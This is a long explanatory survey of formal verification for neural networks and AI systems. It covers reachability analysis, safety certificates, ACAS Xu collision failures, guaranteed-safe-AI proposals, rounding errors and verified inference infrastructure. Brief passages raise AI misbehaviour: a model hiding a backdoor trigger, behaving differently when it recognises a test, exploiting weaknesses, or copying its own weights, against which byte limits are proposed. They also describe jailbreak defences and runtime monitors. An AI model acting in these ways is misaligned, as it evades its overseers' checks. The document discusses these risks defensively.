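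The first of the translation's two steps rewrites a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The memory holds the running total of the exponentials and the running average of the values. Both depend on the last token's query, so a network reading left to right would need separate totals for every possible last token. The published formulas also divide by the total twice, an error that is easy to correct.

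The second step finds the automaton's states by building a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text, a column for every possible ending, and the model's output on the combined text in each cell. For example, if the output depends only on whether the letter "a" appears an even or odd number of times, the table has only two different kinds of row, however long the texts are, and an automaton with two states reproduces it. In general, the number of states needed equals the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. If the rank is too high, the program keeps only the strongest patterns, which gives an approximation with a bounded error.

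One obstacle is the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the length of the text. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings and as many endings, so the table would need more than 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer. Approximation error is another obstacle, because a proof about an automaton that may be wrong by one in a thousand cannot rule out a harmful answer with a probability of one in ten million.

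### The distance to frontier models

The largest standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified have roughly 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Large language models can have hundreds of billions, at least ten thousand times as many. They also have many more layers and process much longer texts, both of which make bounds looser. Nazeri and colleagues could handle models with billions of weights because their method only runs the model and records its internal activity. For the same reason, it gives no upper bound on harm.

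The gap between the properties that have been proved and those that developers need is even wider than the gap in model size. Researchers have proved that a model's classification of a review stays the same when one word's vector changes slightly, and that a tiny transformer usually picks the largest of four numbers. A chatbot developer wants to know that no conversation will lead the chatbot to help with an attack. That requirement covers every possible text and concerns long, randomly sampled answers instead of a single label. It also has no agreed formal specification, which even a much faster verifier would need.

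Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that work on large language models has therefore turned to other kinds of guarantee. Some researchers state statistical limits for prompts drawn from a known distribution. Others prove properties of a program that surrounds the model. Erase-and-Check, for example, removes different sets of tokens from a prompt and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. If an attacker has hidden a harmful request by adding a few tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so Erase-and-Check catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request. Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec instead compare an agent's actions with explicit rules while the agent is working. It is far easier to write a rule about an action, such as deleting a file, than about what a text might lead someone to do.

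## Controllers, world models and guarantees about the physical world

A series of actions can end badly even when each action obeys a sensible rule. Suppose a neural network is meant to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Once a second it receives the car's distance x to the right of the centre, in metres, and shifts the car sideways by −2.5x. A verifier can prove that, for every x, the network steers towards the centre. But the car's next position is x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so each correction overshoots and leaves the car farther from the centre. A car that starts 0.2 metres to the right moves to 0.3 metres to the left, then 0.45 to the right, 0.68 to the left and 1.01 to the right.

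The requirement left out how the car responds. A controller together with the thing it controls, each acting on the other over time, forms a closed loop. If s is the state of the controlled machine, N is the network and F describes how the machine moves, then

next s = F(s, N(s)).

F is a small world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which a system acts. Any guarantee about a closed loop depends on this model.

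### Following every path at once

Reachability analysis computes all the states a closed loop could be in, one step at a time. It begins with a set R₀ of possible starting states and constructs further sets R₁, R₂ and so on, where

Rₖ₊₁ contains F(s, N(s)) for every s in Rₖ.

To compute the next reachable set from Rₖ, a program bounds the network's outputs over Rₖ, for instance with CROWN, and puts those bounds into the equations of motion. If the machine moves continuously, the program must also enclose every state the machine could pass through between readings. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the program covered.

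The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess from one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose x and y measure how far a machine is from its desired state, and

next x = 0.6x − 0.6y, next y = 0.6y + u,

where the network supplies u = 0.6 ReLU(x) − 0.6 ReLU(−x), which equals 0.6x. Both numbers start between −1 and 1, and the machine breaks if x reaches 1.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds x and y within ±1.2 after one step, ±1.44 after two and ±1.73 after three, so the program can no longer rule out a breakdown. After ten steps the bounds are about ±6.2. But the real machine settles down, because each step rotates the point (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin and brings it about 15 per cent closer. After ten steps, every path is within 0.28 of the origin.

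The error comes from using upright boxes. The starting square becomes a tilted square after one step, and the program draws an upright box around it. At the next step, the program treats the box's empty corners as reachable states and draws a larger box to include the states that follow from them. Using tilted or curved shapes, or splitting R₀ into small pieces, reduces the error but takes more computation, and even an exact calculation covers only a limited time.

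### Certificates for all future time

A certificate is a function of the state that can settle the question for all future time, although its conditions concern only a single step. The best known is the Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy that keeps falling. Let s* be a target state at which the system stays once it arrives. On some region around s*, a Lyapunov function V has to satisfy

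V(s*) = 0,

V(s) > 0 for every other s,

V(F(s, N(s))) < V(s) for every other s.

If V and the motion are continuous, every path that starts in a closed, bounded set of the form V(s) ≤ c inside the region approaches the target. For a machine that moves continuously, the last condition is that the rate of change of V along the motion is negative.

In the example, V = x² + y² works. Its next value is 0.36(x − y)² + 0.36(x + y)², which simplifies to 0.72(x² + y²), so V falls by 28 per cent at every step.

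A barrier certificate proves safety without proving that the system settles. It is a function B that satisfies

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state,

if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(F(s, N(s))) ≤ 0.

A path that starts where B ≤ 0 stays there, and no unsafe state lies in that region. For the machine that breaks at x = 1.5, we can use B = x² + y² − 2. Every point in the starting square satisfies x² + y² ≤ 2, a broken machine has x² of at least 2.25, and x² + y² shrinks at every step. This proves that the machine is safe for any number of steps, which interval arithmetic could not prove.

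When random disturbances act on the machine, a similar function, B, can bound the probability that the machine ever reaches an unsafe state. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average at each step, whatever the current state. The probability is then no higher than B's value at the start. For example, if B starts at 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand.

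A common method for finding the function uses two programs. The proposer suggests a candidate, perhaps a small neural network, and the checker searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. Suppose the proposer starts with V = x² + 4y². The checker finds the state (1, 0), from which the machine moves to (0.6, 0.6), and V rises from 1 to 1.8. The proposer adds this state to its training data and produces a new candidate with less weight on y. When it reaches V = x² + y², the checker proves that no state violates the conditions.

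The proposer does not have to be trusted, because the checker rejects bad candidates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes leaving the search for candidates to AI and keeping the checker small and trusted. If the search fails, however, the user cannot tell whether the system is unsafe or the proposer tried the wrong kind of function.

### The 2026 competition on neural controllers

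The main comparison of tools for closed loops is the neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual event that deliberately does not rank its entrants. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, and 12 benchmark problems. All four ran on the same hardware. These are some of the results, with the length of time each property covers in brackets:

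| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows (5 s) | proved in 3 s | proved in 3 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Aeroplane stays within set limits (2 s) | counterexample in 7 s | counterexample in 6 s | counterexample in 2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller (1 s) | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height (5 s) | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | unknown |
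| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training (6 s) | proved in 412 s | proved in 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training on sets of states (6 s) | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking (40 s) | unknown | no result | unknown |

The networks are tiny compared with those that the verifiers described earlier can handle. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, yet no tool proved a property for longer than 20 seconds of operation without shrinking the set of starting states. The difficulty comes from the repeated exchange between network and machine. In the docking problem, simulated paths look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". The problem also leaves little room for error, because a spacecraft that starts at the nearest corner of the allowed region with the highest allowed starting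 speed is moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor property by dividing the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each dimension. The two robot controllers show the benefit of training with verification in mind. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary one and 2 seconds on the one trained using whole sets of states. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, but JuliaReach was several times faster on some of them.

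A verification result can depend on how the control loop is modeled. In one pendulum problem, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and its output stays fixed in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum enters the safe range in time. Immrax can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption it found a path on which the same network brings the pendulum into the safe range too late.

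Another problem concerns VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Pilots can follow the advice with different accelerations, and the tools had difficulty analysing every possible choice, so they were allowed to fix in advance how the pilot would choose. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stayed clear of the intruding aircraft if the pilot always chose the middle acceleration. Both tools found a near collision when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the two aircraft closest together.

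### How ACAS Xu failed in closed loop

ACAS Xu gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft, and Reluplex had proved many rules about single decisions of its prototype networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether following this advice prevents collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, so that sensor noise or a slow pilot could not explain a failure.

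They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run. The number of possible inputs is then finite, so a program can simply run the networks on them without bounding anything, and the networks' size and type hardly matter. The program works backwards from collisions, which here means states with less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation. Bak and Tran divided these states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program repeats three steps:

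1. It picks an advisory that could have come last and reverses one second of flight. At a fixed turning rate the motion is linear, so it can compute the earlier states exactly.
2. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those states and keeps the ones where the networks really would give that advisory.
3. It stops if no states remain, or if the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range and therefore a legitimate starting position.

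If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a chain reaches a starting position, the program replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding. The program usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that also ended in a collision with the original system in control.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The networks turn the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

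Checks of single decisions had missed these failures because such checks do not model how the aircraft move. In the encounter with the slow aircraft, the advice to turn is what the head-on rule requires, and no rule about one output can express that the turn comes too late. In the encounter from behind, a turn is ordinary advice, and a checker would have to follow both aircraft to the collision to find that it is bad.

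In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The intruder's direction hardly changes, but the number that represents it jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A proof of local robustness around one value would not cover the other, because the two numbers are far apart.

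Random simulation finds some of the failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference changed, the average was 0.07 per batch. In that setting, no collision in 150 million simulations involved an aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision involving one at 964 feet per second.

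The method also proved that, for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system never leads to a collision. The check covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the original networks, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to install the rounding step too. The proof also depends on the same favourable assumptions about sensors and intruders, so an intruder that manoeuvres could still cause a collision.

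### Monitors with a verified fallback

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying a complicated controller. They write a simple backup controller, prove that it keeps the machine safe when starting from any state in some region, and install a monitor that switches control to the backup before the machine leaves that region. This design is called the simplex architecture.

In the example of the machine with the barrier x² + y² ≤ 2, the backup is the rule u = 0.6x, which keeps the machine inside the barrier forever. Any other controller can then choose u, even a network too large to verify. Before each step, the monitor computes the next state and allows the choice only if that state is inside the barrier. At (1, 0), the next state is (0.6, u), so the monitor allows any u between −1.28 and 1.28. If the network outputs 2, the monitor uses 0.6 instead. The proof of safety does not depend on how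 the network works, because every step ends in a state from which the backup can take over.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version that predicts at least two steps ahead so that the switch happens in time. The monitor only has to verify that the machine stays recoverable over this short period, which is much easier than predicting its whole future. A monitor can also compare sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switch when they disagree.

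The design needs a safe state to fall back to and a correct model of how to get there. A slow aircraft in the path of a fast one may have no safe manoeuvre left, and a backup that relies on the same faulty equations as the monitor may fail along with it. Comparing sensor readings with predictions helps only if a mismatch appears while recovery is still possible. A cautious monitor will also overrule some harmless choices.

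### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to powerful, general AI systems. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Seshia, a co-author, had in 2016 listed similar components for any proof, but in the 2024 proposal the environment may be a power grid or an economy.

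The world model is needed because harm is usually an outcome in the world and not a property of an output. A specification for a chemical plant's controller might require

P(an explosion within a year) ≤ 1 in a million,

and nobody can calculate this probability from the controller's outputs alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine which risks are acceptable. They also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen.

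The guarantee can vary in strength. It may be a proof that the system always obeys the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that approaches the correct value as computing time increases. If the computation stops early, the estimate may be too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence in very capable systems. Some of their reasons apply to any sample of inputs, which can change over time or be chosen by adversaries. They add that a developer could hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect, and that a system might recognise a test and behave differently outside it. They use bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but engineers later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent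 per decade.

Under this proposal, a large AI model generates a plan or a controller, and a gatekeeper lets that output affect the world only if the verifier approves it. Nobody has to prove anything about the model's weights. The arrangement resembles the simplex architecture, and Ammann recommends adding a runtime monitor and a backup for cases where the world model is wrong.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also signed the 2024 paper, had gone further the year before, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Their examples included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro writes that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI would probably find and exploit every weakness. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark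 proposes rules similar to those for selling medicines, which would ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds.

The stronger version requires proof, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on probability and even estimates. In most fields, the lack of a proof is weak evidence of danger, because very few of the machines people use have one. It is better evidence if an opponent can search a system for weaknesses much more thoroughly than its designers did.

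### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are out of reach in the near term because proofs apply to symbols, not directly to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only errors in the software, and no proof covered the parachute or the ground. One analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

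Dickson's main example is biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and this was among the most advanced simulations of its kind. Society looks even harder to model. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

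Even a perfect model would need measurements of the initial conditions. Google's researchers spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that nobody will have adequate measurements for most AI threats any time soon.

Ammann replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the machine fails at 60, and it does not need every molecule's position. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, it cannot infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it does not require simulating a body. Omohundro proposes a simpler safeguard, in which a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesiser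 would make only those.

The reply about initial conditions succeeds in principle, because reachability analysis starts from a set of states and never needs an exact one. But a larger set makes the result looser, and users of the ARCH-COMP tools could prove some properties only after shrinking the set. Dickson's objection therefore still matters in practice, because a proof can handle only so much uncertainty, and this limit is already noticeable for a quadrotor with 12 variables.

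The objection about biology still holds in most cases. A model can include behaviour that never occurs, but its guarantee is sound only if it includes all behaviour that can occur, and no proof can establish that. Researchers have to find out by experiment, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did when they found that their model of an ordinary computer differed from real implementations. Biologists know much less about cells than is known about computers. Hatfield-Dodds points out that the function of some 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown, and that the necessary predictions would involve quantum chemistry. Ammann's test would also miss a sequence that harms people without entering their cells as a virus, for example by producing a toxin or destroying a crop.

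Omohundro's list avoids the scientific problem because it requires a much weaker guarantee. The proof would establish that the machine makes only approved sequences. This is a realistic use of formal verification, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are biologically safe.

The two sides hardly disagree about society. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on individual people's choices. It suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

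Dickson's argument is weaker where he attributes a belief in zero failure rates to the whole field. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper aims at a quantifiable level of risk, and the paper's definitions support this. Dickson's criticism does apply to claims that a machine "provably cannot" cause some harm in the physical world.

Dickson also expected that AI would not help much until it was already dangerous. He accepted that it would get better at proving theorems, but doubted that it would soon get better at modelling and specification. AI agents now write long machine-checked proofs about software at low cost, so the improvement he accepted has happened. The rest of his objection stands for now, because better theorem proving does not provide missing facts about a cell.

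A proof may also describe a different machine from the one a customer bought. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, but acknowledges that they work only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. This turns Dickson's objection into a hard engineering problem.

Critics have since looked for more general limits. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces theoretical barriers, and that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it matters less if designers can choose systems that are easy to verify.

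None of these replies addresses an objection from Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and declined to sign it. In a comment under Ammann's article, he writes that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but cite a need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought the word unfair so soon after the paper appeared. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide wide protection, particularly if they secured critical infrastructure. This is plausible, but it supports protecting the world against AI more than guaranteeing what a general AI system will do.

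### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt at a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports with £59 million. According to Ammann, the first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

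ARIA had reserved £18 million for an organisation that would develop the machine learning for this workflow. It cancelled this plan in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without special funding. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later announced that Dalrymple had become technical adviser and Ammann programme director.

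In the revised plan of May 2026, the programme also gives up its earlier hope for a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which Ammann writes has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Physical systems remain a later goal, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour is certified.

In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research areas. It merged the programme's area, which *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) defined, into a new one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA states that the old area's remit continues in full and that the change affected no active funding. The programme is due to end in 2027.

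ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The builders must state each proof's assumptions and the kinds of attack it covers. Such proofs are much easier to produce for software than for a cell or a society.

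## Proving the software that runs the model

Most of the verifiers described so far treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. In a car or a data centre, the network runs as a program that rounds its numbers. A compiler turns that program into machine instructions, and a chip executes them. A proof about the formula does not cover errors from the rounding, the compiler or the chip.

### How rounding can break a proof

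A computer stores each number with a fixed amount of precision and rounds the result of every calculation to fit. BFloat16, a short format that Google developed for neural networks, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. The order of additions therefore changes the result:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

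Suppose a network computes y = x + 1 + 1 − 256, and the specification requires y to be at least 1 when x is 256. In exact arithmetic y is 2, so a verifier that uses exact arithmetic proves the property. A program that adds from left to right in BFloat16 returns 0, which violates the specification, while a program that adds the two ones first returns 2. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the same error occurs there if 16,777,216 replaces 256.

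Programmers rarely choose the order of the arithmetic themselves. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processors, and software libraries have several ways of computing a convolution. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains that small rounding errors build up over many operations, so the same network can give different outputs depending on which optimisations the software uses.

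Rounding can also destroy a property that is obvious on paper. SoftSign is a simple function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, Manino and colleagues found that SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 but SoftSign(15.00000286) is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input in the denominator gives 16.00000286, which the computer rounds up to 16.00000381, and dividing by this larger number makes the result too small. A verifier working in exact arithmetic would prove that SoftSign is monotone even though the program's version is not.

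An error of less than one part in ten million makes no difference to someone estimating the life of a bearing, but it can change a model's answer when two labels have almost the same score. An attacker can look for inputs where this happens. As George and colleagues recount, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that people can exploit numerical error to refute robustness claims. In such a case, the verifier may have reasoned correctly about the formula, but the claim was false of the program.

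One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. If rounding can change any score by at most e, and the leading score beats every other by more than 2e in exact arithmetic, the program will choose the same label that exact arithmetic would. The developer needs a value of e that holds for every order of operations the software might use. A cautious value may be so large that the verifier can no longer prove the property for inputs near the boundary between labels.

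### Verifying the code itself

Another remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary code, and they follow the rules of rounded arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights and biases. They knew the right answer for each program in advance, either because they had built it in or because they had tried every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number since there are only about 4.3 billion possible values.

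On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 per cent and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one in five of their answers was therefore wrong, which is a poor record for software meant to provide certainty. The tools varied widely, so the average does not describe any one of them.

The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. An earlier study had found that software verifiers could not prove that two methods of multiplying matrices give the same result once the matrices were larger than about ten by ten. Mathematical functions such as tanh were also difficult because the C language leaves their exact results to whoever writes the library, so a verifier may be unable to determine what the program will compute. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, some of it from a library whose algorithms other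 researchers had formally verified, but the verifiers' results hardly improved.

Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the test set. The larger version, released in late 2025, has had a more moderate effect so far. It is now part of the main annual competition for software verifiers, which gives developers a reason to improve their tools' performance on it.

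For now, a developer can verify a formula with millions of weights or a program with about one layer. The developer can also prove the network's properties on the formula, separately prove that the program computes that formula, and use software to check that the two proofs fit together.

### Checking the proof instead of the prover

In a proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects any that is wrong. The proof can therefore come from a careless student or an unreliable AI model. Users don't have to trust its author, but they do have to trust the kernel and the definitions in the statement being proved.

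Neural network verifiers can use the same arrangement by issuing certificates, as Marabou does. Bound propagation shows why checking is easier than searching. In the earlier example, a ReLU unit whose input z lay between −2 and 2 had the upper line z/2 + 1. The graph of ReLU bends upwards, so a straight line that is at or above it at both ends is also above it between them, and the checker only has to compare the two at those ends. At z = −2 the line and ReLU are both 0, and at z = 2 they are both 2, so the line passes. If a bug had produced z/2 + 0.9 instead, the line would be at 1.9 when z = 2, below ReLU's value of 2, and the checker would reject it.

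A checker of this kind could also have caught the false proofs on networks with average pooling described earlier, provided it had its own correct definition of pooling. A checker that takes its definitions from the verifier will repeat any mistakes in them.

TorchLean, the framework that George and colleagues built in the proof assistant Lean, is an attempt to make everyone use the same definition of a network. Developers normally write a network in one program, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the network. Some exporters record the operations from a single run, so they miss any part of the program that runs only for other inputs. An image network also has to fill in the missing pixels beyond the edge of a picture, and two programs may do this differently. A robustness proof for the wrong version is valid, but it does not apply to the network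 that people actually run.

TorchLean defines a network once, as a graph of basic operations, and uses that definition to train, run and verify it. The definition includes the sizes of all the lists and tables, so Lean rejects a network whose layers do not fit together. External verifiers such as those in the CROWN family can still do the difficult search, but Lean checks their certificates against the graph before accepting the result.

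George and colleagues also proved that, for every graph of the supported kind, the training procedure that works backwards through the layers computes the correct derivative, as long as the rule for each individual operation is correct. The theorem covers all such networks, including ones no one has designed yet, but it does not show that a trained network will perform well.

TorchLean can speed up calculations by handing them to a graphics processor, which runs small specialised programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). George and colleagues have not verified these programs, and they explicitly mark where control passes to them. Anyone running a network on a graphics processor therefore has to assume that these programs compute what the graph specifies. CompCert's proof connects C source code to machine instructions, but TorchLean appears to have no equivalent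 for graphics processors.

### A chain of proofs for drug doses

Vancomycert, the antibiotic case study by Sirman and colleagues, combines a proof about a network with one about the patient it doses. The network sets each dose based on the patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and current drug concentration. Marabou checks the safe limit for a single dose, and a Rocq proof extends the guarantee to any number of doses.

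Suppose the limit is 20 units, the current concentration is 12, and every 100 milligrams raises it by at most 1. A dose of 700 milligrams then takes it no higher than 19. The concentration is still below 20 at the next dose, so the same argument applies again. Rocq can extend this step to any number of doses by mathematical induction, which avoids the growing errors that limit reachability analysis. The argument requires the concentration to peak after each dose before the next one is given.

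The specification language Vehicle translates the same property into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq, which removes the risk that a person copies it incorrectly from one to the other.

Only Marabou's answer remains unchecked. Rocq imports the network's property as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof, so an error in Marabou would carry over into the final theorem. A checker inside Rocq for Marabou's certificates could in principle replace the axiom with a proof.

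A second, smaller weak link is the handling of exponentials in the formula for the peak concentration. Vehicle cannot express them exactly, so Sirman and colleagues calculate approximations outside the system and enter them on the command line. To be safe, these approximations must make the predicted peak slightly too high. Whether each exponential should be rounded up or down depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it removes it, and the published explanation reverses the two cases. A specification that followed it would allow doses slightly above the true limit. The difference would be negligible with accurate approximations, but checked proofs are meant to rule out this kind of mistake, and Rocq does not check this step.

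The remaining uncertainty is medical. Sirman and colleagues kept the proof manageable by using a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of fluid, although more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The network also learned from synthetic data. The result is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that the controller is ready for patients.

### The systems around the model

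A language model relies on ordinary software to reach its users. An inference server queues their requests, runs the model on shared graphics processors and sends back the answers. Other programs encrypt connections, store the weights and log what happened. A flaw in any of these can expose a customer's data or let someone steal the model, even if the model itself behaves well. RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this infrastructure. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) has opened that question to public discussion.

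Proving this software correct is attractive mainly because its requirements are much easier to write down than "never give a harmful answer". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists several such requirements. Verified network software could help guarantee that a machine or an AI agent cannot upload more than a set amount of data. Verified logging could guarantee that records are complete and unaltered. Where several agents share a machine, a verified mechanism could limit how fast information passes between them.

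The upload limit is a useful guarantee that requires no understanding of the model. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the machine can send out at most 1 gigabyte a day, stealing them over the network would take at least 1,000 days. The proof would be about counting bytes, so it would hold even if the model were trying to copy its weights. The limit would not stop someone from carrying away a disk, or protect a secret as short as a password.

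Researchers have started to build such components. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that aims to produce inference-serving software with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA funds the project through the call for verified security software described in the previous section. The dangers it names include attacks that make the service unavailable and failures to isolate customers whose requests share a graphics processor. Isolation can be clearly defined in mathematical terms as the requirement that changing one customer's request must never change what another customer receives. Timing is harder to cover because heavy use by one customer can slow the service for everyone.

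*High Voltage*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes a more limited test, which RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded. Galois and Math, Inc. will attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up encrypted connections for WireGuard, a program for private networks. They aim to prove that this code follows the protocol and handles memory safely. The code already runs on real machines, so its developers did not write it with a proof in mind.

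RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further, proposing to design the whole facility around security. Designers would include only the features each component needs and apply formal methods to the most critical components, down to the circuits. The software would be fixed, and outside connections and physical access would be restricted. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software also suits formal verification, because every update means redoing part of the proof, but a commercial provider that changes its software every week would find it much harder to accept.

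### Proofs written by AI

All these proofs have quickly been getting easier to produce. The two largest examples from autumn 2026 concern ordinary software, but developers could also apply the methods to an inference server.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which runs programs on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

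According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs code on many inputs and reports any crash. The matching specification states that the code does not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Converting the tests automatically meant nobody had to write 123 specifications by hand. The tests had also been in use for years, so they were likely to exercise the right parts of each library.

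The proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V processors, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof in Rocq, or more than 30 lines per instruction. This is too long for a person to review in reasonable time, but Rocq checks it automatically. During the work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It was a buffer overflow, where a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it.

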